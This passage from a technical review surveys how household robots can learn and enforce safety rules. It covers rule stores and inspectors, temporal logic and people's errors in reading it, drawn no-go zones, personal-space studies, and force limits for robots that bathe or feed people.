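In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) also had a robot work out its own rules from camera images, and they recorded which step caused each failure. A real four-legged robot succeeded in 26 of 30 runs. One failure came from an overly cautious rule, the others came from misidentifying something or putting a rule in the wrong place, and none came from the filter. For a household system, checking what the robot understood and where it put the boundary is therefore probably more useful than improving the filter.

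### Choosing from a store of rules

A household that teaches its robot for a year could end up with dozens of rules, most of them irrelevant to any one task. A language model that receives all of them may overlook the one that matters. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning with an Explicit Constraint Space*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the rules as text in a reusable store and train a small model to choose the ones that apply.

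The software describes the scene in words, adds the task, and converts the result into a list of numbers. It also converts each stored rule into a list of numbers. The small model then uses the task and scene to place a boundary among the rules and selects every rule on one side of it. This differs from picking the rules worded most like the task. For example, "Keep liquids away from electronics" resembles any request that mentions a cup, but it applies only if there is liquid in the cup and a device nearby.

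Wu and colleagues trained the model on 50 scenes and tested it on 150 combinations of task and scene, drawn from 50 new scenes, with 93 rules to choose from. It found 37.5% of the rules that applied, and 40.2% of those it selected were correct. It chose exactly the right set in four of the 150 cases (2.67%). Choosing the same number of rules by similarity of wording did worse on all three measures, at 24.3%, 26.1% and zero. If eight rules apply to a task, the model finds about three on average, which would be far too few if nothing else checked the plan.

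A second model, the Safety Inspector, therefore looks at the image, the selected rules and the planned steps. It passes the plan or returns a corrected set of rules, and the planner tries again. After three failed inspections, the robot calls for human help. In 390 test cases from 30 new scenes, the best version made the right pass-or-fail decision 97.7% of the time. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one 67.1% of the time. The paper does not report how many of the wrong decisions rejected safe plans and how many passed unsafe ones, although only passing an unsafe plan could hurt someone.

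The software can also add a rule to the store when the Inspector identifies one that is missing and another language model approves it. Wu and colleagues tested this on 50 scenes in five groups of ten. Human reviewers judged the final plan safe and complete in three scenes of the first group, then four, two, two and five in the later groups. This is weak evidence of improvement because the groups were small and varied in difficulty. Adding rules this way also means that a robot could accumulate rules its owner never gave and has never seen. Since the rules are plain text, the robot could show each new one to the owner before saving it.

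In Wu and colleagues' real-robot examples, the robot moves a bottle or a pair of scissors aside before starting the requested task. Their method chooses steps such as grasping an object or putting it down, so it still needs a lower-level filter to control the motion.

### Rules that do not fit the template

Feng and colleagues' template has no field for what the robot is carrying, so a rule like "Never pass the cup over someone's lap while the tea is hot" would lose its condition. The robot would either avoid laps all the time or ignore the rule. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) keeps rules as short conditional sentences, such as never touching a person while holding a knife, so the planner can still hand someone a towel without breaking the rule.

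Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe a robot that wipes up paint with a cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. The cloth may look clean when folded, so the robot should not wipe a pale chair with it until it has checked that the cloth is clean. Temporal logic can express such a rule, but the robot also needs evidence that the rinsing removed the paint, not just a record that rinsing started.

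They also describe a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. A rule to keep the robot's arm away from the pitcher doesn't help, because moving the lamp pulls the pitcher off the table. The owner just wanted the pitcher not to break, but a buffer distance cannot express that.

One alternative is to do without a template. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a neural network that takes camera images, the user's sentence and a proposed action, and estimates whether the action will lead to a violation. In principle, this can cover spills and toppled objects as well as distances. In simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, the network reduced violations and worked to some extent for rules it was not trained on. Tabbara and colleagues also found that adding a safety rule to the instructions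 of a general robot policy could have little effect on its actions, which is a good reason to keep a separate filter.

The drawback of using a network is that nobody can read how it interpreted the owner's sentence. A robot that uses a template can tell the owner that it will stay below 0.3 m/s within half a metre of the crib, and the owner can correct the rule if it is wrong. This seems very useful in a household, even if some rules don't fit the template.

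### When rules conflict

Feng and colleagues' filter obeys every rule at once by taking the lowest of all the rule values. Two sensible rules can together block the robot completely. Suppose the vase and the armchair are 1.2 m apart, and the owner wants the robot to stay 0.5 m from each. A robot 0.5 m wide needs a gap of 1.5 m, so it can't get through. Unless the robot reports which two rules are blocking it, the owner won't know why the tea hasn't arrived.

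Rules can also conflict in an emergency. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. Taking 0.87 seconds to stop reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees. If a child runs in front of a robot carrying hot tea, stopping fast enough to follow the rule against collisions could break the rule against spills. Tsai and colleagues propose setting priorities beforehand, so that the robot puts avoiding the person ahead of limiting the spill.

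Tsai and colleagues argue that if a homeowner has closed a room to the robot and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, the robot should treat the guest's words as a request and leave the rule unchanged. Most current robot policies don't make this distinction, because they receive one instruction and don't record who gave it or what authority that person has. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social behaviour, includes a related test in which the robot must treat a delivery person differently from a resident.

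### When the robot should ask

A robot that asks about every sentence would tire the user, but one that guesses could be dangerous. KnowNo, an earlier method for ambiguous instructions, has a language model propose several actions and uses conformal prediction to keep a subset that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If more than one action remains, the robot asks. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes the user always answers correctly.

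Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, bases the decision on the cost of each mistake. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about an unsafe one costs 2, asking about a clear one costs 1, and refusing a clear one costs 4. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that an instruction is clear, and the only other possibility is that it is unsafe, the expected costs are:

carry out: 20 × (1 − p)

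ask: p + 2 × (1 − p)

refuse: 4 × p

The robot minimizes its expected penalty by carrying out the instruction if p is above 18/19 (about 95%), refusing if p is below 40%, and asking in between. An owner who worries more about accidents could raise the accident penalty from 20, and the thresholds would change accordingly.

Derner's software estimates the probabilities from a language model's repeated answers and its ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. In tests on written instructions, which no robot carried out, the software approved none of the 142 unsafe ones. That is a good result, although software that wrongly approves 2% of unsafe instructions would still approve none of 142 about 6% of the time. Each decision took eleven calls to the language model.

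CATWAY judges requests to do something. A new safety rule needs different penalties, because a robot that refuses or ignores a rule about a vase leaves the vase unprotected. If the owner says "stay away from the blue vase" and the robot sees two, it can avoid both until it gets an answer. Tsai and colleagues similarly recommend that a robot unsure about a physical fact look again or ask, and until then keep to a constraint that is safe whichever possibility is true.

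### Whose sentences researchers have tested

Santos and colleagues wrote their own commands from fixed patterns, such as "Avoid the" followed by an object. Feng and colleagues also tested a fixed list of instructions, and Brunke and colleagues took their rules from a language model. None of these studies measured how well lay users phrase safety rules, so the 52 correct readings out of 60 may not hold for users who change their minds mid-sentence or point and say "that thing over there".

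The best evidence about lay speakers comes from robots that feed people. *VoicePilot* (2024) reports a study in which 11 people aged 72 to 91, most with no experience of controlling a robot, watched an instructional video and then spoke to a feeding robot through a GPT model. Most completed each task within three attempts, and they generally felt in control. But only six succeeded on the first attempt when the task was to get a scoop of food "quickly".

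Words like "quickly" and "larger" caused trouble partly because people mean different things by them. Earlier in the project, the GPT model also chose speeds inconsistently when it could pick any value up to 80 degrees per second, and a scale from 0 to 5 made its choices more consistent. "Careful" is similarly vague, and Feng and colleagues' template also allows any number for the buffer distance and speed limit. A short scale that the owner has seen demonstrated might work better than letting the language model pick a new number each time.

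At an earlier public demonstration, people had to wait a few seconds for the robot to respond, and some repeated themselves because they couldn't tell whether it had heard them. The researchers added sounds to show that it was listening or working on a request. They also added spoken commands to pause and stop, but these went through the language model too. A delay could be dangerous if the robot were handling hot tea rather than a spoonful of yoghurt, so a home robot would need a stop command that bypasses the language model.

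## Drawn no-go zones and temporal logic

Owners of robot vacuums already set formal constraints, usually without thinking of them that way. The vacuum maps the home, the owner draws a box around the rug on a phone map, and the robot stays out of the box. This doesn't require a language model to interpret "careful" or identify which object is the crib. But people can draw the box in the wrong place, and many household rules can't be expressed by drawing a box.

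### What the robot stores

A home robot's map is usually a grid of small cells, each with a probability that something occupies it. *Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) defines a border on such a map by a chain of points on the floor, a seed point on the side to be closed off, and an occupancy probability for that side. The chain can close around a rug or form an open line across a doorway. The software extends an open line to the walls.

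The software then gives every cell on the seed's side the chosen probability. At 100%, the planner treats the rug like a wall. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019), in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, suggest that 75% could one day mean that the robot should avoid an area unless it has to enter, which would turn the constraint back into a penalty.

Drawing a no-go zone's border directly on the map tends to be inaccurate because people find it hard to match points on a bare grid to points on the real floor. Sprute and colleagues therefore looked for ways to mark the border in the room itself.

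### Drawing around a carpet

In the 2017 study, 15 people with limited robotics skills each used three tools to keep a robot off a carpet measuring 2 m by 1.25 m. The first was a tablet that showed the live camera image with the border drawn over it, so the user only had to point it at the corners. With the laser pointer, the robot followed the spot of light around the carpet, and its path became the border. The visual markers worked the same way, except that the user held them in front of the robot's camera. Another non-expert then drew ten other borders five times with each tool to test the effect of practice.

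The researchers scored accuracy by overlap:

overlap = area in both the drawn and the true zone / area in either

| Tool | Time, new users | Overlap, new users | Time, practised user | Overlap, practised user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 40 s | 68.5% | 27 s | 85.3% |
| Laser pointer | 112 s | 66.4% | 79 s | 84.6% |
| Visual markers | 129 s | 65.5% | 85 s | 86.6% |

The tablet was about three times as fast because nobody had to wait for a robot to drive around the carpet. The tools did not differ significantly in overlap.

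The effect of a 68.5% overlap depends on where the error lies. A zone that is 16 cm too large on every side still protects the whole carpet, while a zone of the right size that sits 37 cm too far along the carpet has the same overlap but leaves a 37 cm strip open to the robot. For an owner who wants to protect the carpet, it is therefore safer to draw the zone too large.

In the 2019 study, 15 people used a laser pointer with and without three ceiling cameras that could also see the spot. Their tasks were to close off a room, close off a carpet, and confine the robot to a dirty corner. With the cameras, they finished between 2.2 and 2.8 times as fast and found the job less demanding. The success rate was 91% either way, and the seed point caused every failure. Participants had no trouble drawing the line, but some were confused about which side of it to mark with the seed. In the carpet task,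 a seed on the wrong side would confine the robot to the carpet it was supposed to avoid.

*A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (2019) tested a tablet, a laser pointer, markers and an on-screen interface with 25 participants. The participants rated the tablet highest for intuitiveness, comfort, ease of learning and feedback, although 36% preferred the laser pointer.

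### Rules that don't fit on a map

Drawn zones have the same limits as NEO's "no go" zones. They can't move with a person or a vase, apply only while tea is hot, or express order, as in "stay off the rug until someone has wiped your wheels". Asking owners which zones they would relax, as Wilde and colleagues did, makes the zones less rigid but doesn't remove these limits.

Temporal logic can express rules of all these kinds. It is a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The robot tracks a list of facts, such as "on the rug" and "wheels wiped", each true or false at any instant. A trajectory then becomes a sequence of these true-or-false lists, and a formula is true or false of the whole sequence.

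The best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), takes the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" and adds a few operators for time. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, list four:

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G | true at every instant from now on | always (not on the rug) |
| eventually | F | true at least once, now or later | eventually (tea on the table) |
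| next | X | true at the next instant | if (stop pressed), next (standing still) |
| until | U | the second fact becomes true at some point, and the first holds up to then | (not on the rug) until (wheels wiped) |

The vacuum's no-go zone is the formula in the top row. Operators can also go inside one another. "Whenever the robot opens the fridge, it must close it later" becomes:

always (fridge opened → eventually (fridge closed))

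The arrow means "if … then". "Always" at the front is easy to leave out, but without it the rule would apply only to the first instant.

### The margin of a formula

The rule "whenever the robot carries a hot drink, it stays at least 0.5 m from people" needs a measured distance as well as true-or-false facts. Signal temporal logic (STL) allows both, and it can also attach time limits to the operators. The rule becomes:

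always (carrying a hot drink → distance to the nearest person ≥ 0.5 m)

The distance is to the person's position at that moment, and the condition before the arrow means the rule applies only when the robot is holding something.

STL can also measure by how much a trajectory obeys or breaks a rule. This margin is usually called robustness. For "distance ≥ 0.5", the margin at one instant is the distance minus 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the trajectory, because a single violation breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the largest, because the condition only has to hold once.

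Suppose the robot carries hot tea past the armchair and measures distances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.45 m:

margin = smallest of (0.9 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0.5, 0.45 − 0.5)

= smallest of (0.4, 0.1, −0.05) = −0.05

The negative sign means the robot violated the constraint by 5 cm. If it had put the tea down before the third measurement, that measurement would not count and the margin would be 0.1.

A planner can use this number to look for a trajectory with a larger margin. But the calculation covers only the moments when the robot took a measurement. At 1 m/s and five measurements a second, the robot moves 20 cm between readings, so it could come too close and back away without any reading below 0.5 m.

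### Safety Chip: from a sentence to a blocked action

Few owners will write formulas, so the obvious next step is to have software write them. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built such a system at Brown University for robots that get their plans from a language model. Those plans are lists of steps such as "walk to the kitchen" and "grab the book".

The software translates each rule in stages. It first replaces the phrases that refer to things with letters, so the paper's example, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", becomes "Don't pick up A before putting B in C". A language model turns this pattern into a formula. The software also matches each phrase to an item in a fixed vocabulary and substitutes those items for the letters. In the example, "fish" became "salmon" and "fridge" became "freezer", so the matching can change a rule even if the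 logic is right. Someone who knows LTL then checks the result.

The software joins all the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a diagram of numbered situations with arrows between them. The automaton keeps track of the part of the past that matters to the rules. For "turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book", it needs three situations:

1. The machine has not been on yet. Picking up the book leads to situation 3, and turning on the machine leads to situation 2.
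2. The machine has been on. The robot may pick up the book.
3. The robot has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can repair that.

Before each step, the software works out which arrow the step would follow. If the arrow leads to a violation, the software blocks the step and a language model explains the problem to the planner, which proposes something else. In one run with ten rules, the robot had to deliver a book to a shelf. The software stopped it from grabbing the book too early and later twice blocked it from finishing, because it hadn't visited a statue, which it had to do once it went through the hallway, and because it still had to put mail on a table.

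### What Safety Chip's perfect score depends on

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each, using GPT-4 for planning. One set of tasks had only rules about the order of visiting rooms. The other had more varied rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

| System | Room rules: task done | Room rules: no violation | Object rules: task done | Object rules: no violation |
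|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The researchers then gave a real four-legged robot two tasks with up to ten rules. Safety Chip again had no violations. The planner with the rules in its prompt obeyed them in 34% of runs, and in no runs with more than five rules. When the rules made the task impossible, Safety Chip stopped, while the other systems continued and broke the rules. Today's language models would probably follow rules in a prompt more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023, but a prompt still can't block a step that breaks a rule.

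The 100% was achieved with correct information about the world. Once the formulas are right, an automaton that blocks every violating step can fail only if that information is wrong, and the tests ruled this out. In simulation, the software read the position and condition of every object directly from the simulator. On the real robot, it also had access to the objects' states, and the researchers assumed no mechanical failures. A camera in a home may not be able to tell hot tea from cold water. If the software records "hot drink" as false when the cup holds hot tea, the automaton will let the robot carry it over someone's lap, and the formula will count as satisfied.

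The automaton also works on whole steps. Its vocabulary covers facts such as where the robot is and what it has grabbed, but not distances. Enforcing the half-metre rule would still need a filter that checks the robot's motion.

The method also depends on experts to check the translated rules. Without their check, the robot broke a room rule in 16% of runs, and mistranslated rules also stopped it from finishing some tasks. An owner at home would have to check the translations alone or trust them.

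### Can people read the formulas?

Yang and colleagues justify the expert check by citing Greenman and colleagues, who found that people make fewer mistakes reading LTL than writing it. That study began when two of its researchers went to a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Greenman and colleagues then tested students taking a logic course and researchers who had used LTL. Their questions were about very simple systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights.

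| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the hot-drink rule would apply only at the first instant. A robot that starts the day empty-handed on its charger would satisfy the rule, no matter what it did later.

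People misread "until" in the opposite direction. In LTL, "(not on the rug) until (wheels wiped)" requires someone to wipe the wheels at some point. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, missed this. A related operator, weak until, drops the requirement and is usually what people mean by "don't do this before that". Safety Chip uses weak until in its ten-rule example but the strict version in its pie example, which would require the robot to put the fish away even on a day when nobody wants pie.

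All these people had studied LTL, but *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) included people who had not. Its 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups that work on formal logic. Each saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with an STL rule that the blue team's plans would obey. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

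The rules appeared in three formats: the bare formula, a version that replaced the symbols with English words and put the conditions on separate, indented lines, and a decision tree with a condition at each branch. Participants received explanations and practice questions with feedback for all three.

They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. They mostly recognised good rules, but when a rule allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An owner might likewise approve a household rule after picturing the robot doing the job properly, without checking what else the rule allows.

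Participants were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Those familiar with formal logic scored somewhat better, but they were very confident whether or not they were right. Participants liked the English format best, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

The task was harder than most household checks because participants had to consider every possible plan in an unfamiliar game. The rules in the study had 17 to 49 symbols, so they were much more complex than a rule like "always (not on the rug)". The results apply better to long lists of interacting rules, which a household could accumulate within a year.

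### Better notation, training and examples

One remedy is to break up long formulas, which Luo and Liu (2024) do with a hierarchical notation in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic*. An instruction to place a circle first, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart takes nine clauses in the ordinary notation. In theirs, the top line gives the order of three stages, and a separate line defines each stage.

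In an online study, participants matched each formula to one of four English descriptions. With the levels, they chose correctly 86.3% of the time and took 47 seconds, compared with 65% and 78 seconds without them. This is a large improvement, but the study was small and its participants had scientific or technical backgrounds. Luo and Liu also excluded five of the 25 participants for low accuracy, and these were the people most like a typical owner. The formulas described sorting tasks, so the study didn't test whether participants could spot a dangerous gap in a formula.

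Training has been less encouraging. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people better at checking STL rules through active learning, a standard classroom method. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built an automated tutor around the known misconceptions. The tutor is designed for learners who already understand basic logic, and few people would take a course just to set a no-go zone at home.

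Examples may be more useful than lessons. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates examples of what a formula means so that the writer can compare them with the intended meaning. The paper's authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful for their own formulas about driving.

### Keeping the formula out of sight

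A natural reply to these studies is that owners never need to see a formula, because software could translate their sentence into logic, translate the logic back into English and ask whether that is what they meant.

This would catch some errors, such as "freezer" for "fridge", but miss others, because the English can be as ambiguous as the original sentence. Both versions of "until" naturally translate back as "The robot stays off the rug until someone has wiped its wheels", so the owner would approve either. Similarly, Siu and colleagues' English format removed the symbols, but people still had to work out what the rule allowed.

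If the robot spends the day in the kitchen and never goes near the rug, most owners would find that acceptable even if nobody wipes its wheels. This rules out the strict version of "until".

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, base their method on questions of this kind. The software lists every LTL formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far. It takes its current best guess and another formula from the list, constructs a sequence of events that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. The answer eliminates every formula inconsistent with it, including at least one of these two. If no sequence can distinguish the two formulas, they are equivalent, and the software drops the second without asking the user.

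In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The software found the formula for this rule after 16 labelled sequences when it was also told that the object should be delivered after a pickup, compared with 20 without that remark. Across 36 target formulas, it always found the right one when it compared all the candidate formulas, and it needed fewer than seven questions on average after the first ten labelled sequences. In some cases it started with millions of candidates.

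An owner could answer that many questions in one sitting, but the answers came from a simulated teacher that was given the correct formula. As with Xie and colleagues' corrections, one mistake by a person could permanently rule out that formula.

End-user programming could also use examples. The owner builds a routine on a screen from blocks such as "fill the cup" and "go to the armchair". A model checker, a program that follows every path through the routine, can then show the owner one that breaks a rule, such as a detour past the sofa with a full cup when a door is closed. The owner has to judge only that path. The checker still needs a correct formula, perhaps from a list that engineers have prepared.

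## Limits around the body: personal space, touch and force

Someone has to choose the distance in a rule such as "stay at least half a metre from people". The right distance depends on who the person is, what the robot is doing and how the person feels that day, whereas a few centimetres rarely matter around a vase as long as nothing touches it. A robot that washes or dresses someone has to touch them, so it also needs a limit on force.

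### How close people let robots come

In *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) had 30 people walk up to a robot, which also approached them, either by itself or under remote control. People with experience of pets or robots accepted shorter distances. When the robot's head pointed at the person's face instead of their legs, the minimum comfortable distance grew for women and shrank for men. People with negative attitudes toward robots wanted more space when the robot approached.

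Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020), in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, give the distances in that study as 0.25 to 0.52 m. In their own experiment, 40 people walked up to a small humanoid on a raised platform, three times each, and stopped 47.7 cm away on average. The standard deviation was 11.3 cm between people but 4.9 cm for the same person across the three sessions.

Those two figures support setting a separate limit for each person. If the distances follow a bell curve, a robot needs to stay about 66 cm away to suit 95% of people. For a person whose average distance is known, that average plus 8 cm is enough 95% of the time. The participants had to read instructions on the robot's chest, though, which probably influenced where they stopped.

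The robot's posture matters too. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a 1.18 m tall humanoid walked straight towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s, and they clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, and the room was either 2.5 or 5 m wide.

| Forward reach of arms | Average stop, narrow room | Average stop, wide room | Distance that would suit 80% of people |
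|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. When the robot's arms were stretched out by 45 cm, the average stopping distance increased by only 31 to 36 cm, so people let the robot's hands come 9 to 14 cm closer than they had let its chest. A distance rule therefore has to specify which part of the robot it applies to.

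A robot can also lower its arms to get closer to people. With its arms fully extended, it would have to stop 1.47 m away to suit 80% of people. Gao and colleagues calculated that if it then lowered its arms and continued to 1.10 m, only 7.8% of people would want to stop it, compared with 35.8% if it kept them extended. They did not test how people react to a robot that lowers its arms in front of them.

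All these approaches were from the front and at one speed. Earlier studies found that the direction of approach changes the distance people accept. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites evidence that people want more room when a robot passes faster. Mood may also matter. In a survey in *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024), respondents tended to agree that they want more distance from other people when angry.

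### Finding one person's limit

Suppose the owner accepts a robot passing at 0.9 m and rejects 0.6 m. The limit lies somewhere in between. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the owner will accept a distance d is:

P(acceptable) = (d − 0.6) / 0.3

This gives 67% for 0.8 m and 50% for 0.75 m. While the estimate is uncertain, the robot should stay 0.9 m away, because passing too close is usually worse than taking a detour. This may rule out up to 30 cm of floor that the owner would have let it use, which could block its route in a small living room.

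Asking about 0.75 m halves the range whatever the answer. Three such questions reduce it to less than 4 cm, and more questions add little if the same person's answers vary by about 5 cm between sessions. But if the robot has to demonstrate each distance, the first question has a 50% chance of making the owner uncomfortable. Trying 0.85 m first lowers that chance to 17%, but the answer provides only 0.65 bits of information instead of 1.

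Asking users to compare two distances is less useful here, because their preference doesn't show whether either distance is acceptable. A stop signal does mark a limit, but users usually give it after the robot has come too close. Gao and colleagues recorded the distance after the robot had stopped, so their figures also reflect how far it moved during reaction time and braking.

### Reading signs of discomfort

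People can be uncomfortable without stopping the robot. In Gao and colleagues' study, 36 of the 41 participants felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room, and comfort ratings there were slightly lower. But stopping distance did not differ significantly between the rooms. A robot that learned only from the mouse clicks that stopped it would have missed the difference in comfort.

Participants' pupils were also wider in the narrow room, which suggests that an eye tracker could detect what the clicks missed. But pupils also respond to attention and mental effort. In the wide room, they were wider when the robot's arms were down than when they were fully out, even though people found the arms-down posture most comfortable. A robot that treated wide pupils as a sign of discomfort would have wrongly learned that people there were more comfortable with its arms fully out. *SensHRPS*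 (2025) describes a project to estimate people's comfort from their gaze as they interact with a lifelike humanoid.

Leaning away is easier to interpret, at least for people. Lehmann and colleagues programmed their robot to lean back when someone came too close, and most participants understood why. It is harder for a robot to interpret the same movement in a person, since someone in an armchair may lean away from it to reach a book. Gao and colleagues also note that some people show no visible response. It seems safest for a robot to widen a limit or ask a question when it detects signs of discomfort, but never to narrow a limit because it detects none.

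### When the robot has to touch someone

A robot that touches people needs two force limits. The maker sets a fixed one to prevent injury, perhaps following a standard for personal-care robots, and no feedback should be able to raise it. The user's personal limit lies inside it:

permitted force = the smaller of the maker's limit and the personal limit

If the maker allows 30 N on the upper arm and the user is comfortable with 12 N, the robot may press with up to 12 N. The user can ask for firmer washing, but only up to 30 N.

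Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, estimated starting values for personal limits from a survey. They asked 98 people, 49 of whom reported a disability, where on the body they would accept a helper robot's touch. The software combines the answers with published pain limits:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (people who chose this body part / people who chose the most popular part)

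If a body part has a pain limit of 100 N, and half as many people would accept touch there as on the most popular part, its comfort limit is 35 N. This is a rough guess, because people who are willing to be touched somewhere may not tolerate force there, and the respondents were only imagining the robot.

The user then corrects the guess by speaking. For example, the software interprets "my stomach hurts a bit" as a request for slightly less force on the abdomen. In a test with 11 people, ten preferred to describe their discomfort rather than give a number in newtons.

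When a robot arm reaches across someone to wash their shoulder, it may also rest on their chest, and reducing the force in one place can increase it in the other. PrioriTouch therefore learns which contacts to relieve first. After a complaint, the robot moves away, tries different priorities in a simulation for about 50 seconds, then resumes. Lower-ranked contacts can still exceed their comfort limits, so these limits work more like penalties than safety constraints. Seven of eight people who tried PrioriTouch in a bed-bathing test preferred it to a simpler method, but safety and comfort ratings were almost the same for both.

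In *RABBIT*, Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier bathing robot that adjusted its force only once, before it started. Comfort averaged 4.83 out of 5 among the 12 people who tried it, including one who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. The researchers acknowledge that a single adjustment may not be enough if the user's preferences change during the wash.

A single force limit per body part may also be too simple. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) reports that when clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand steadying the patient, not the one wiping. Someone may accept firm support under the arm but want only a light touch from the sponge. For dressing, *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) describes asking participants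 after each trial whether the robot's force was appropriate.

### Coloring Between the Lines

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a personal limit inside a fixed one to whole plans. To feed someone, the paper's robot has to decide where to put the plate, how to position its arm, which sauce to use and how the user will signal that they are ready. Many plans satisfy the fixed constraints that engineers write, such as avoiding collisions, and the robot learns personal constraints only to choose among those plans.

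The robot also experiments only within this set. While learning, it picks the plan for which it is least sure whether the user's personal constraints hold. In the distance example, it would try 0.75 m, where the chance of acceptance is 50%. If engineers had fixed a minimum of 0.8 m, it would try 0.8 m instead.

For numerical personal limits, the software tracks how likely each possible value is but enforces the most likely one. When the owner has accepted 0.9 m and rejected 0.6 m, every value in between fits equally well, so this rule does not by itself ensure that the robot keeps the larger, more cautious distance. In one simulation, the robot assumed that it could dust any surface until the user objected, which is reasonable for dusting but would not be for touching a sore shoulder.

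Silver and colleagues tested the method in three simulations, where a robot cooked meals, cleaned surfaces or handed books to a person in bed. In the book task, the robot had to learn both which books the person liked and how far they could reach. In all three, the robot learned faster and satisfied the simulated users better with this method than with four alternatives, including one in which it explored without considering what it still needed to learn.

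In an online study, 60 people, 13 of whom had been fed by someone else as adults, planned five meals with a simulated feeding robot. They answered questions about sauces, signals and whether the robot's arm blocked their view in a picture. From the second meal onwards, they significantly preferred the personalised choices to those of a version that did not learn.

Only one person tried the real robot. They completed four meals online, and the robot served the fifth. It moved the plate to keep the person's view clear. When a drink that was not in the earlier meals appeared, the robot moved the drink and plate for the same reason. This shows that a learned limit can carry over to a new object, but not how often it will.

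The researchers also simulated cases where no safe plan satisfies the user. A cooking robot that dropped the personal constraints in these cases always served a meal but met the user's preferences only 21% of the time. One that kept them met the preferences 95% of the time but completed only 31% of its tasks. A robot can drop a constraint about a blocked view of the television, but it should stop and explain why if the constraint concerns a painful joint.

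Preferences also change. When the researchers shifted a simulated user's preferences by up to 10% at regular intervals, a robot that kept using old answers got steadily worse. It recovered quickly if it discarded them after each shift, so a home robot might need an easy way for users to tell it when their preferences have changed.

### Limits drawn from the surroundings

Some limits depend on what is happening in the room. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong et al., 2026) describes E²-CARE, a caregiving system that maps the people, the objects and the robot, including any tool it is holding. Engineers set the hard limits in advance, such as a minimum distance from people. A language model writes the soft limits from the task, the map and the user's stated preferences. For instance, if someone is watching television while the robot feeds them, the arm should stay out of their line of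 sight.

At each step, a filter looks for the command with the lowest total cost:

total cost = (change from planned command)² + sum of (soft-limit violations)²

This sum leaves out the hard limits because the filter rejects any command that breaks them. A mistake by the language model can therefore make the robot block someone's view, but the filter still enforces the minimum distance.

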